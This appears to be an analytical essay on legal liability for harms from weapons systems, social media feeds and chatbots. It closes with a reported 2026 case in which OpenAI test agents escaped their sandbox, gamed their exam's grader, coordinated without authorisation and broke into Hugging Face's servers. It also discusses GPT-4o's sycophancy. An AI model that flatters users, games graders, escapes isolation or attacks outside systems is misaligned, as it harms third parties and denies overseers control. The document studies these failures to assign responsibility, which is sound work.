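A state can be responsible under international law even when nobody is guilty of a crime. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Soldiers' official conduct counts as the state's own, even if they exceed their orders. Nobody has to prove that an individual was at fault unless the obligation requires it. A responsible state must repair the harm as fully as it can by restoring what was lost, paying compensation or making a formal acknowledgement or apology.

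In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The navy disciplined nobody. A federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by relatives against the government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In 1996 the United States settled a separate case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal responsibility.

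State responsibility has gaps too. The laws of war often require armed forces only to take feasible precautions, so a state that took reasonable care may have breached no obligation even if its forces made a mistake. Victims also usually depend on their government to pursue a claim. Britain had little reason to bring one against its closest ally over the Tornado, and allies often agree in advance to waive such claims, as NATO members do with certain claims against each other over the deaths of service members on duty.

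### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, addresses the errors of 2003 more directly than criminal law does. It dates from January 2023 and covers the design, testing, fielding and use of such weapons. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the directive's core has not changed since the first version in 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

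| Who | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Designers | Let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force; make the controls and the system's status easy for trained operators to understand |
| Testers | Check the hardware and software, and show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts |
| Commanders and operators | Use the weapon with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement |
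| Senior officials | Review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding |

These duties address several of the criticisms made after the Patriot shootdowns. Realistic tests for Iraq would have included thousands of friendly flights, some with broken IFF. Better displays might have shown the crew how weak the evidence for a missile was. But the directive exempts some supervised systems from the senior review, including those that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks. An automatic missile defence system with a human supervisor could therefore avoid the review, but it would still have to be tested.

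The directive deals more with preventing mistakes than with how to respond to them. It creates no new offence and gives victims no right to compensation, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to concerns about accountability. That criticism is fair with regard to punishment, but a written duty to test makes it easier to show that someone neglected that duty.

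CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the policy within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest published.

The update will have to address software that recommends targets for a person to approve. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Pentagon push to use AI-powered systems in large operations, including in Venezuela and Iran, and notes that the directive does not set specific testing protocols for this newer technology. Swissinfo notes that reports of the United States using AI to identify targets in the Middle East do not rule out human control. A person's approval may keep a system outside the definition of an autonomous weapon even if that person exercises little judgement. The Patriot crew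 also approved their target, but they had a minute to decide and had been instructed to trust the computer.

Developers may also have less say over how armed forces use their systems. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new Pentagon policy that requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic for refusing to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. A government that overrides a developer's restrictions takes on more responsibility for the consequences, because it knowingly uses the system in a way its maker tried to prevent.

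### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. An earlier draft by the group, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), held states and individuals responsible for their decisions about such weapons because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It applied this principle to the weapon's whole life cycle and called for measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

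The group's chairman told delegates that the final report contains measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, explainable and traceable. Those provisions would have helped investigators, because the broad criteria that matched the Tornado were a design choice, and without traceability it is hard to establish who made such a choice and why.

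In November the treaty's members met to decide whether to start negotiations on binding rules, which most of them supported by Human Rights Watch's count. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that the United States was expected to oppose them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, the meeting ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and talks will continue until 2028. NPR reported that countries will spend two years suggesting rules, which could be binding or optional.

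Even the agreed wording may add little to existing law. When the report was adopted, Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards, according to a United Nations transcript. Other countries may disagree, but without a treaty no court is likely to settle the matter soon.

### Whether the chain of command closes the gap

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing international law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. This position has some merit, because armed forces record who gave an order, who approved the rules of engagement and who sent a weapon into the field. They can also punish carelessness without proving a war crime, and can compel soldiers to explain their actions. Few technology companies have such clear systems of responsibility. The Cove, an Australian Army website,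 quotes NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply" to the use of AI.

A more recent accident shows how much an inquiry can learn from those records. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, without major injury to anyone. The Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes an investigation that reconstructed events almost minute by minute. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. According to Janes, the navy also blamed a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across its group of ships. Such inquiries can give families the explanation Kiener thinks they are owed, whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

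But the chain of command is best at judging the people who use a weapon, and the Tornado's destruction depended heavily on decisions made elsewhere. The army could say who had fired and which rules they had followed. Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's names anyone responsible for adjusting the target criteria to Iraq before the battery was deployed. Someone could have adjusted them, since according to the board they did not reflect what was already known about Iraq's weapons. The gap in responsibility came from how the military had divided the work, not from the machine's autonomy, and the military could narrow it by making a named officer approve a weapon's target criteria for each campaign.

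## Engagement feeds and chatbots before the courts

American law shields a military contractor that built what the government specified. Companies that sell to the public have no such general protection, and a consumer who is hurt can sue over the specification itself. Thousands of people have sued technology companies over systems that held people's attention or won their approval, which is what the makers rewarded them for doing.

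### Where a bad objective fits in product liability

Product liability, the branch of injury law that covers harm from goods, recognises three kinds of defect. A pressure cooker that leaves the factory with a cracked lid and bursts has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from its own plans. If the plans allow anyone to open the lid while the pot is under pressure, every cooker has a design defect. If the maker knows that some foods block the valve and doesn't tell buyers, the claim is failure to warn.

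A misspecified objective, such as ranking videos by how long people will watch them, is a matter of design, because every copy of the software matches its plan. That makes the injured person's case harder to prove. The maker of a cracked lid is liable however carefully it ran its factory, and the injured person can show the defect by comparing the lid with the maker's own drawings. In a design case the product matches the drawings, so the court has to decide whether the company should have designed it differently.

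Under a failure-to-warn claim, a company may have a duty to tell parents that its feed keeps some children up all night, even if nobody knows how to build a better feed. But a warning does not change the feed's objective, and a child may be unable to act on it.

### Two tests for a design

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The test works well for brakes that fail at low speed. California's courts reserve it for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and few jurors know how a feed chooses its next video.

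The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states make the plaintiff show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

That requirement is less daunting for objectives than it sounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model suggests that every practical objective leaves something out, but a plaintiff doesn't need a complete one, only a reasonable one that would have been safer. Imagine a video app with a million teenage users. Design A ranks each video by m, the number of minutes the user will probably watch. Design B uses a second prediction, r, the chance that the user will later tell a survey they regret watching:

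score = m − 10r

A compilation of pranks might have m = 12 and r = 0.6, and a guitar lesson m = 9 and r = 0.1. Design A puts the pranks first, by 12 to 9. Design B puts the lesson first, by 8 to 6. Suppose the company tries each design for a year, with these results:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $100 million | $91 million |
| Cost of the surveys | none | $3 million |
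| Teenagers seriously harmed by the feed | 600 | 200 |
| Their losses, at $50,000 each | $30 million | $10 million |

Design B costs the company $12 million a year and prevents $20 million of harm, so a court that accepted these figures could find Design A defective. If Design B prevented only 200 of the injuries, it would prevent $10 million of harm, less than its cost, and the court would not find Design A defective on this comparison. Lawyers would also argue over whether money earned by keeping teenagers up late should count as a benefit.

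Design B still uses a proxy, so a system trained on it might learn to favour videos that people regret but won't admit to regretting. The test can still be applied, because it only compares the two designs and doesn't require either to be right. It is hard, though, to establish how many teenagers each design would harm. A carmaker can crash a prototype, but only the company that runs a feed can easily try two objectives on similar groups of users, and it may prefer not to measure the harm.

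### The trial of Meta and YouTube

The first Los Angeles case to reach a jury involved a young woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. Her lawyers challenged the design of the platforms rather than any particular post or video. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, they argued that the companies had deliberately engineered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the algorithms that amplify content to maximise engagement at the expense of young users' safety.

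In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the Los Angeles cases, dismissed the plaintiffs' strict product liability claims but allowed them to sue for negligence, so the jury never applied either of the tests for a defective design. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors had to say whether the company was negligent in YouTube's "design or operation", and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. A substantial factor need not be the only cause or even the main one. They also had to decide whether YouTube knew, or should have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise it, and whether a reasonable company would have warned users.

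On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes to every question about both companies and awarded K.G.M. $6 million. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her throughout, according to Good Morning America, and California requires nine. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury blamed the companies for her depression and anxiety, assigning 70% of the responsibility to Meta, which owns Instagram, and 30% to YouTube. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) gives the punitive award against each company.

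| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

Hollingsworth LLP says the jury found that the companies knew their design choices were likely to be dangerous. But a juror could have answered yes on the verdict form after deciding only that YouTube should have known. The punitive damages are better evidence of a guilty state of mind. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so the jury must have found something worse than carelessness.

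The verdict reveals little about objectives themselves, because the jurors gave a single answer covering everything in YouTube's design and operation. Nobody can tell whether they objected to the ranking system, the notifications or the lack of a stopping point. They also weren't required to name a better design. But under negligence law, they didn't have to settle the argument that made the hospital algorithm hard to judge. Even if an engagement objective suits a company that sells advertising, the company can be negligent if a reasonable designer would have protected children from the objective's effects.

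### Design and content under Section 230

Meta and YouTube's main legal defence was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. The section stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For example, if a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. The companies also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers their decisions to carry lawful material.

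Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design, which is the company's own conduct. They follow *Lemmon v. Snap*, a case about a Snapchat feature that let users add their speed to a photo. Many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 mph, and three young men died in a crash after one of them opened the feature in a speeding car. In 2021 a federal appeals court let their parents sue because Snap's alleged duty was to design a reasonably safe product, which it could have done without removing anything its users had posted.

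*Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the court repeatedly told jurors at K.G.M.'s trial not to consider content. After the verdict, Meta argued that K.G.M.'s addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photos. Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's features caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared."

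A feature that contributed to K.G.M.'s harm is not excused just because the videos also contributed. Meta is right that the videos matter, since autoplay would hold nobody's attention if they were all blank. But the test under Section 230 is whether the company could have met its duty without changing what it published. It could switch off autoplay or stop sending notifications at night without removing any videos.

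A ranking objective is harder to separate from content. Moving from Design A to Design B in the invented app changes only which videos people see, and choosing what to show people is much of a publisher's work. In 2023, a federal judge in Oakland overseeing a parallel group of lawsuits held that Section 230 barred design claims over endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive engagement. If higher courts agree with her, plaintiffs could win claims about autoplay but still be unable to challenge the objective that determines what plays next.

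In July, YouTube joined Meta in appealing the K.G.M. verdict, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The second Los Angeles test trial produced no verdict. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, which left Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled with two teenagers during the trial, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

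### A chatbot rewarded for pleasing people

A feed learns from what people watch, while a chatbot can learn from what they say they like. This went publicly wrong for OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophancy arose. OpenAI trains a model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, which scores each response with several reward signals. These signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and their weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

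OpenAI did not publish its weights, but invented ones show how a useful signal can do damage. Suppose that the reward has two parts and that w is the weight on the main one:

reward = w × main signal + (1 − w) × user feedback

A user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight w of 0.9 and feedback has the remaining 0.1, the candid answer has the higher total, 0.76 to 0.54. If w is 0.5 and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.70 to 0.60.

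OpenAI's early assessment was that the update had weakened the main signal, which had held sycophancy in check. It blamed the feedback buttons only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

The checks before release had the same flaw as the training. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect of a model that flattered them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

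OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and said it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. That seems right, since users rated only single answers and had no say in how OpenAI used the ratings. OpenAI had also put its purpose in writing. Its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was quicker to monitor and reverse its mistake than the makers of the hospital algorithm, but the mistake affected the public rather than being confined to a video game.

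In a lawsuit over harm from the update, the previous version would be an obvious candidate for a reasonable alternative design, because it already existed and OpenAI could restore it in a day. Courts generally don't allow a later repair as evidence of negligence, for fear that companies would stop making repairs, so a jury might not be able to treat the restoration as proof of fault. But California's Supreme Court held in 1974 that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict product liability, which gives plaintiffs a practical reason to want a court to call a chatbot a product.

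### Garcia and whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability developed for tangible goods and has generally excluded services. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should extend it to the features of social media platforms, just as the state's courts adapted consumer protection to new technology a century ago. Courts have also declined to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had become gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms, reasoning that the printed book was a product but the information in it was not.

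*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the questions of whether a chatbot app is a product and whether its output is protected speech. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional roles. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In May 2025 a federal judge let her claims over defective design and failure to warn go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for those claims where they concerned defects in the app, not ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

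The ruling only allowed the case to continue. Mondaq describes the product question as still open, and the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

The judge's distinction would somewhat favor claims about objectives. A single sentence from a chatbot looks much like a line in the mushroom book, but a training process that rewards approval is part of how the company built the system, and it affects millions of conversations whatever their subject. A plaintiff would still have to use particular sentences to show that the process had produced something dangerous, so a court couldn't entirely separate the process from the sentences at trial.

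Section 230 should matter less in chatbot cases than in cases about feeds, because it protects a service from liability for information that others provide, and a chatbot composes its own replies. According to Mondaq, plaintiffs argue that Section 230 does not cover human-like design, lasting memory or interactions built for engagement.

### Raine, misuse and causation

Adam Raine, aged 16, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, their complaint alleges that the chatbot encouraged and even instructed him in self-harm. The Raines rely partly on strict liability and the consumer-expectation test. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes their claim that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer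 would expect. That test may suit a chatbot better than a feed, because most people have a firm idea of how anyone should respond to a suicidal child.

Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so his parents' case concerns an earlier version of the model.

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of the product. It said ChatGPT's terms barred under-18s from using it without a parent's consent and anyone from bypassing its safeguards. It also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

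A manufacturer can't escape liability just because a customer broke its rules, since both tests for a defective design cover reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use. Standing on a chair to reach a high shelf is misuse, but chair makers know that people do it. It seems about as predictable that teenagers would use a chatbot for homework and then start confiding in it. OpenAI's post on sycophancy could help either side, because in it the company recognised that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" but said it had not seen this as much a year earlier. If a jury finds that the use was foreseeable and that Adam was partly at fault, California's rules on shared fault could reduce the damages without ending the case.

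Causation may be harder for the Raines to prove. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party liable for another person's suicide, because they treated it as an independent act that broke the chain of causes. They have become less reluctant where the death was foreseeable. The court can read what the chatbot wrote and when, which is unusually full evidence, but it can't tell from the conversations what Adam would have done if the chatbot had answered differently.

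A plaintiff who wanted to blame the objective would also have to show that the reward caused the chatbot's replies. A chatbot might go along with a suicidal user because training rewarded agreement, or because its safeguards failed for some other reason. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Either fault could be a design defect, but only the first is a fault in the objective, and the evidence needed to distinguish them is mostly in OpenAI's training records. The Raines can win under the consumer-expectation test without settling this, because that test concerns how the product performed, not why.

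In February 2026 a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Several of these claims, if true, would fit a system that had learned to agree with its users. In November the families were still arguing in San Francisco over whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

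Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. This foreseeability argument is stronger there than in *Raine*, where the person at risk was the user rather than somebody else.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, making many of the same accusations that Meta had settled with a group of states in August, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state can usually ask a court to order a company to change its conduct, whereas bereaved parents who win mostly receive money.

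### Can a court order a new objective?

*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) asks what such an order could achieve, and begins with the example of a drone. Engineers were training it to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and someone carried it back in. The drone followed its rules "to a T", but it learned to leave the circle when it was far enough from the centre, because it would then be carried back. Lemley and Casey worry that a judge who writes instructions for a machine could make the same mistake as the engineers, with less technical knowledge.

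People read sensible exceptions into an order. A landowner under a court order not to cut timber can still fell a rotten tree that is about to hit the neighbour's house. Software may lack this common sense, so an absolute ban works like an infinite penalty. Lemley and Casey imagine a court ordering self-driving cars never to hit pedestrians. The cars might avoid ordinary streets and jam the motorways to remove a tiny risk. A better order would weigh one harm against another, but the judge would then have to design the software's objective.

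Complying with a court order may also be difficult. The owner of a system often can't alter its code, and even the developer may be unable to remove what the system has learned. A court can forbid the use of race in a program that predicts reoffending, but the program may then rely on street addresses, which can serve nearly as well. Removing information can also create a different unfairness. Men reoffend more than women, so a program that ignores sex will overstate the risk that women pose.

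The GPT-4o episode suggests that this part of the argument is weaker for a developer that keeps its old models. OpenAI didn't have to train out each flattering habit, because it could restore the previous version. A rollback would not help if the old version were the dangerous one, as the Raines allege.

Damages avoid some of these difficulties because they leave the choice of objective to the company. If the company behind the invented video app had to compensate every teenager the app harmed, Design B would save it $20 million a year in damages for a cost of $12 million, and the company would switch without being told to. But if only one victim in three sued and won, the saving would be less than $7 million and the company would keep Design A. Punitive damages can make up the difference. Lemley and Casey warn, however, that if a system already counts the harm correctly, an added legal penalty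 will make its decisions worse.

Where money isn't enough, Lemley and Casey suggest that courts order a result and let the company work out how to reach it. American courts can't just tell a defendant to obey the law, so the order has to be specific. Their example is a car that must stop if the chance of a pedestrian entering the junction exceeds 0.2%. They would also give companies time to test the new code, because hurried fixes tend to create new faults. Orders to change software can also reach products already in use. Courts in intellectual property cases have made companies send out updates that removed features from devices people had bought.

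A specific result is itself a proxy, though. If a court ordered Meta to halve the number of teenagers who used Instagram for more than three hours a day, the company could meet the target by cutting them off at two hours and 59 minutes, or by moving them to another of its apps. A court would need somebody to watch for this, much as a monitor now oversees RealPage. Judges who tried to reform prisons and school districts in this way often issued increasingly detailed orders, and Lemley and Casey doubt that courts will want to repeat the experience.

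The last resort is to shut the system down. Lemley and Casey would allow it when the harm is serious, no gentler remedy works and others can replace most of what the system offers. The US Federal Trade Commission took a step in this direction in 2021, when it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos without proper consent. Shutting down a popular chatbot would meet more resistance. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained about losing its warmth that the company restored it to paying customers within days.

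## The 2026 Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to pass a cybersecurity exam. No person had told them to break in, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice. Hugging Face had no part in the test, whereas most of the people in the feed and chatbot lawsuits had been using the product they say harmed them. The incident resembles the story that Carro and Lagnado gave their volunteers, in which an AI told to make money decides to rob a bank. Prosecutors, state officials and a non-profit have had to decide whom to pursue over the break-in.

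### Cheating on a hacking test

The exam, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a software weakness to retrieve an answer known as a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company wanted to find out what its models could do, so it tested them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

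The agents were supposed to work without internet access and, in most cases, without contact with each other, but they got past the controls meant to isolate them. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that, between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

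Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other models, datasets or applications.

### Rewarded cheating and tasks without an exit

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, persisting on tasks that looked impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. It illustrated reward hacking with the boat from CoastRunners, which it had written about ten years earlier.

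The evidence on reward hacking comes from a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI reviewed the records and found that agents had cheated in complicated ways more and more often as the run went on, for example by searching for hidden files or for the code that graded them. Training then reinforced this behaviour. One agent, which had to recreate a software package, briefly questioned whether it was allowed to obtain and copy the original, and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." It then copied the original into its submission and received a high reward.

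OpenAI says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to what happened in July. That caution is reasonable, because the company has not reported comparing the model with a similar one that was not rewarded for cheating. But the explanation fits what Anthropic found in 2025, when models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in other ways.

Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were ones that none of OpenAI's models had solved before it. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the 898 in the test but 93% of those discussed, so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had. The agents responsible for most of the damage had also used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and some turned to riskier methods the longer they worked.

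A simple calculation shows why an agent might never stop. Suppose a grader gives one point for the right flag and nothing for any other result, and let p be the agent's chance of finding the flag if it carries on:

expected score for carrying on = p

expected score for stopping = 0

Continuing gives the agent a higher average score than stopping, however small its chance of success p, because the score does not depend on how the attempt affects anyone else. If the grader instead gave 0.1 points for stopping and reporting that the task could not be done, an agent with a 2% chance of success would score higher on average by stopping. OpenAI did not use ExploitGym to train the agents, so these calculations describe habits that training could have taught them, not points they were collecting at the time.

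OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Such rewards are hard to set. If stopping is rewarded too highly, models will give up on tasks they could have solved. A grader also can't verify that a task is impossible unless somebody knows the answer, and some ExploitGym tasks may have no known solution.

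### Was this faithful pursuit of the objective?

Most of the agents already had a passing answer before they attacked Hugging Face, so the hack was not another case of a system doing exactly what its objective rewarded.

According to METR and Redwood, within about four hours the agents had found a general way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But some of them had read in a paper about ExploitGym that the published grader also checks whether an agent found the flag through the intended weakness, so they concluded that a stolen flag would fail. OpenAI was actually using its own version of the grader, which did not make that check. The table compares the goals involved.

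| Version of the goal | What would satisfy it | Had the agents met it before the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's purpose | Honest attempts that show what the models can do | No |
| The grader OpenAI actually used | The right flag | Yes, in most cases |
| The grader the agents expected | The right flag, found through the intended weakness | No |

An agent that followed the written objective literally would have submitted its stolen flag and stopped. It would still have cheated, but it would not have attacked Hugging Face. Many agents instead spent days trying to satisfy a stricter grader that OpenAI was not using. METR and Redwood found that agents most commonly joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI concluded that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score."

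The agents' mistake about the grader does not rule out blaming their training. Agents that break into a company to fool an imaginary grader have still learned to put passing above almost everything else. The mistake explains why they didn't stop earlier, but not why they were willing to attack an outside company. That willingness must have come from somewhere else, and training that rewarded cheating is the obvious place to look.

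Some agents moved even further from the objective. They stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might help the group. No grader, real or imagined, rewarded this. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents legitimately worked together on shared tasks. If so, this part of the incident was closer to goal misgeneralisation than to reward hacking, and responsibility for it lies with whoever decided that the model had been tested enough to run with so few safeguards.

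The agents' written reasoning is also evidence of what they knew. One noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", before adding, "Yet goal solution." Another held back because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part, including one that described the break-in as "clearly unethical".

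A person who thought an act was arguably unauthorised and did it anyway would be at least reckless. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what drives a model, but here the refusals support it. Agents that saw the same message board behaved differently, so neither the objective nor the presence of other agents made the attack inevitable. It is hard to argue that models couldn't have known better when they sometimes recognise a limit and sometimes cross it. It is even harder to excuse the developer, who could have read the agents' reasoning as they wrote it.

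### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI's own account shows that warnings had reached the company weeks before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4 to 5 July | Heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal system, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
| By 8 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the system and resumed its cybersecurity tests |
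| 10 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 to 20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and then to their part in the break-in |

According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. As with the Patriot's faulty identification system, people in the organisation had the relevant knowledge, but those able to act on it apparently did not. That may excuse the leaders, but it does little to excuse the company, which decides how warnings are passed between its teams. OpenAI has accepted that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

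OpenAI also had precautions that it did not use in the tests that led to the hack. It monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the models in those tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

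These figures probably overstate how effective the precautions were in July, because OpenAI had since used hindsight to improve its monitoring. OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, but METR and Redwood did not assess its safeguards. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

Even allowing for this, OpenAI looks more blameworthy than it did in 2016, because a reasonable developer has to take more care as the possible harm grows. Its boat in 2016 could not harm anything outside a video game. In 2026, OpenAI gave capable models the task of breaking into software, removed some of their safeguards, and left a working alarm switched off.

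### Who blamed whom

OpenAI accepted responsibility in general terms and stressed how new the problem was. In July a spokesperson called the hack "unprecedented" and promised a technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. In August OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a warning shot for the world about dangerous actions "that no human directed".

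That last phrase is accurate but leaves out what humans did decide, including which safeguards to remove. Lawyers at Ballard Spahr quote one critic who called the incident "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI". Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, thought OpenAI had treated its announcement mainly as publicity. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he wrote that if he had committed a serious computer crime, lawyers and not marketing staff would have written his press release.

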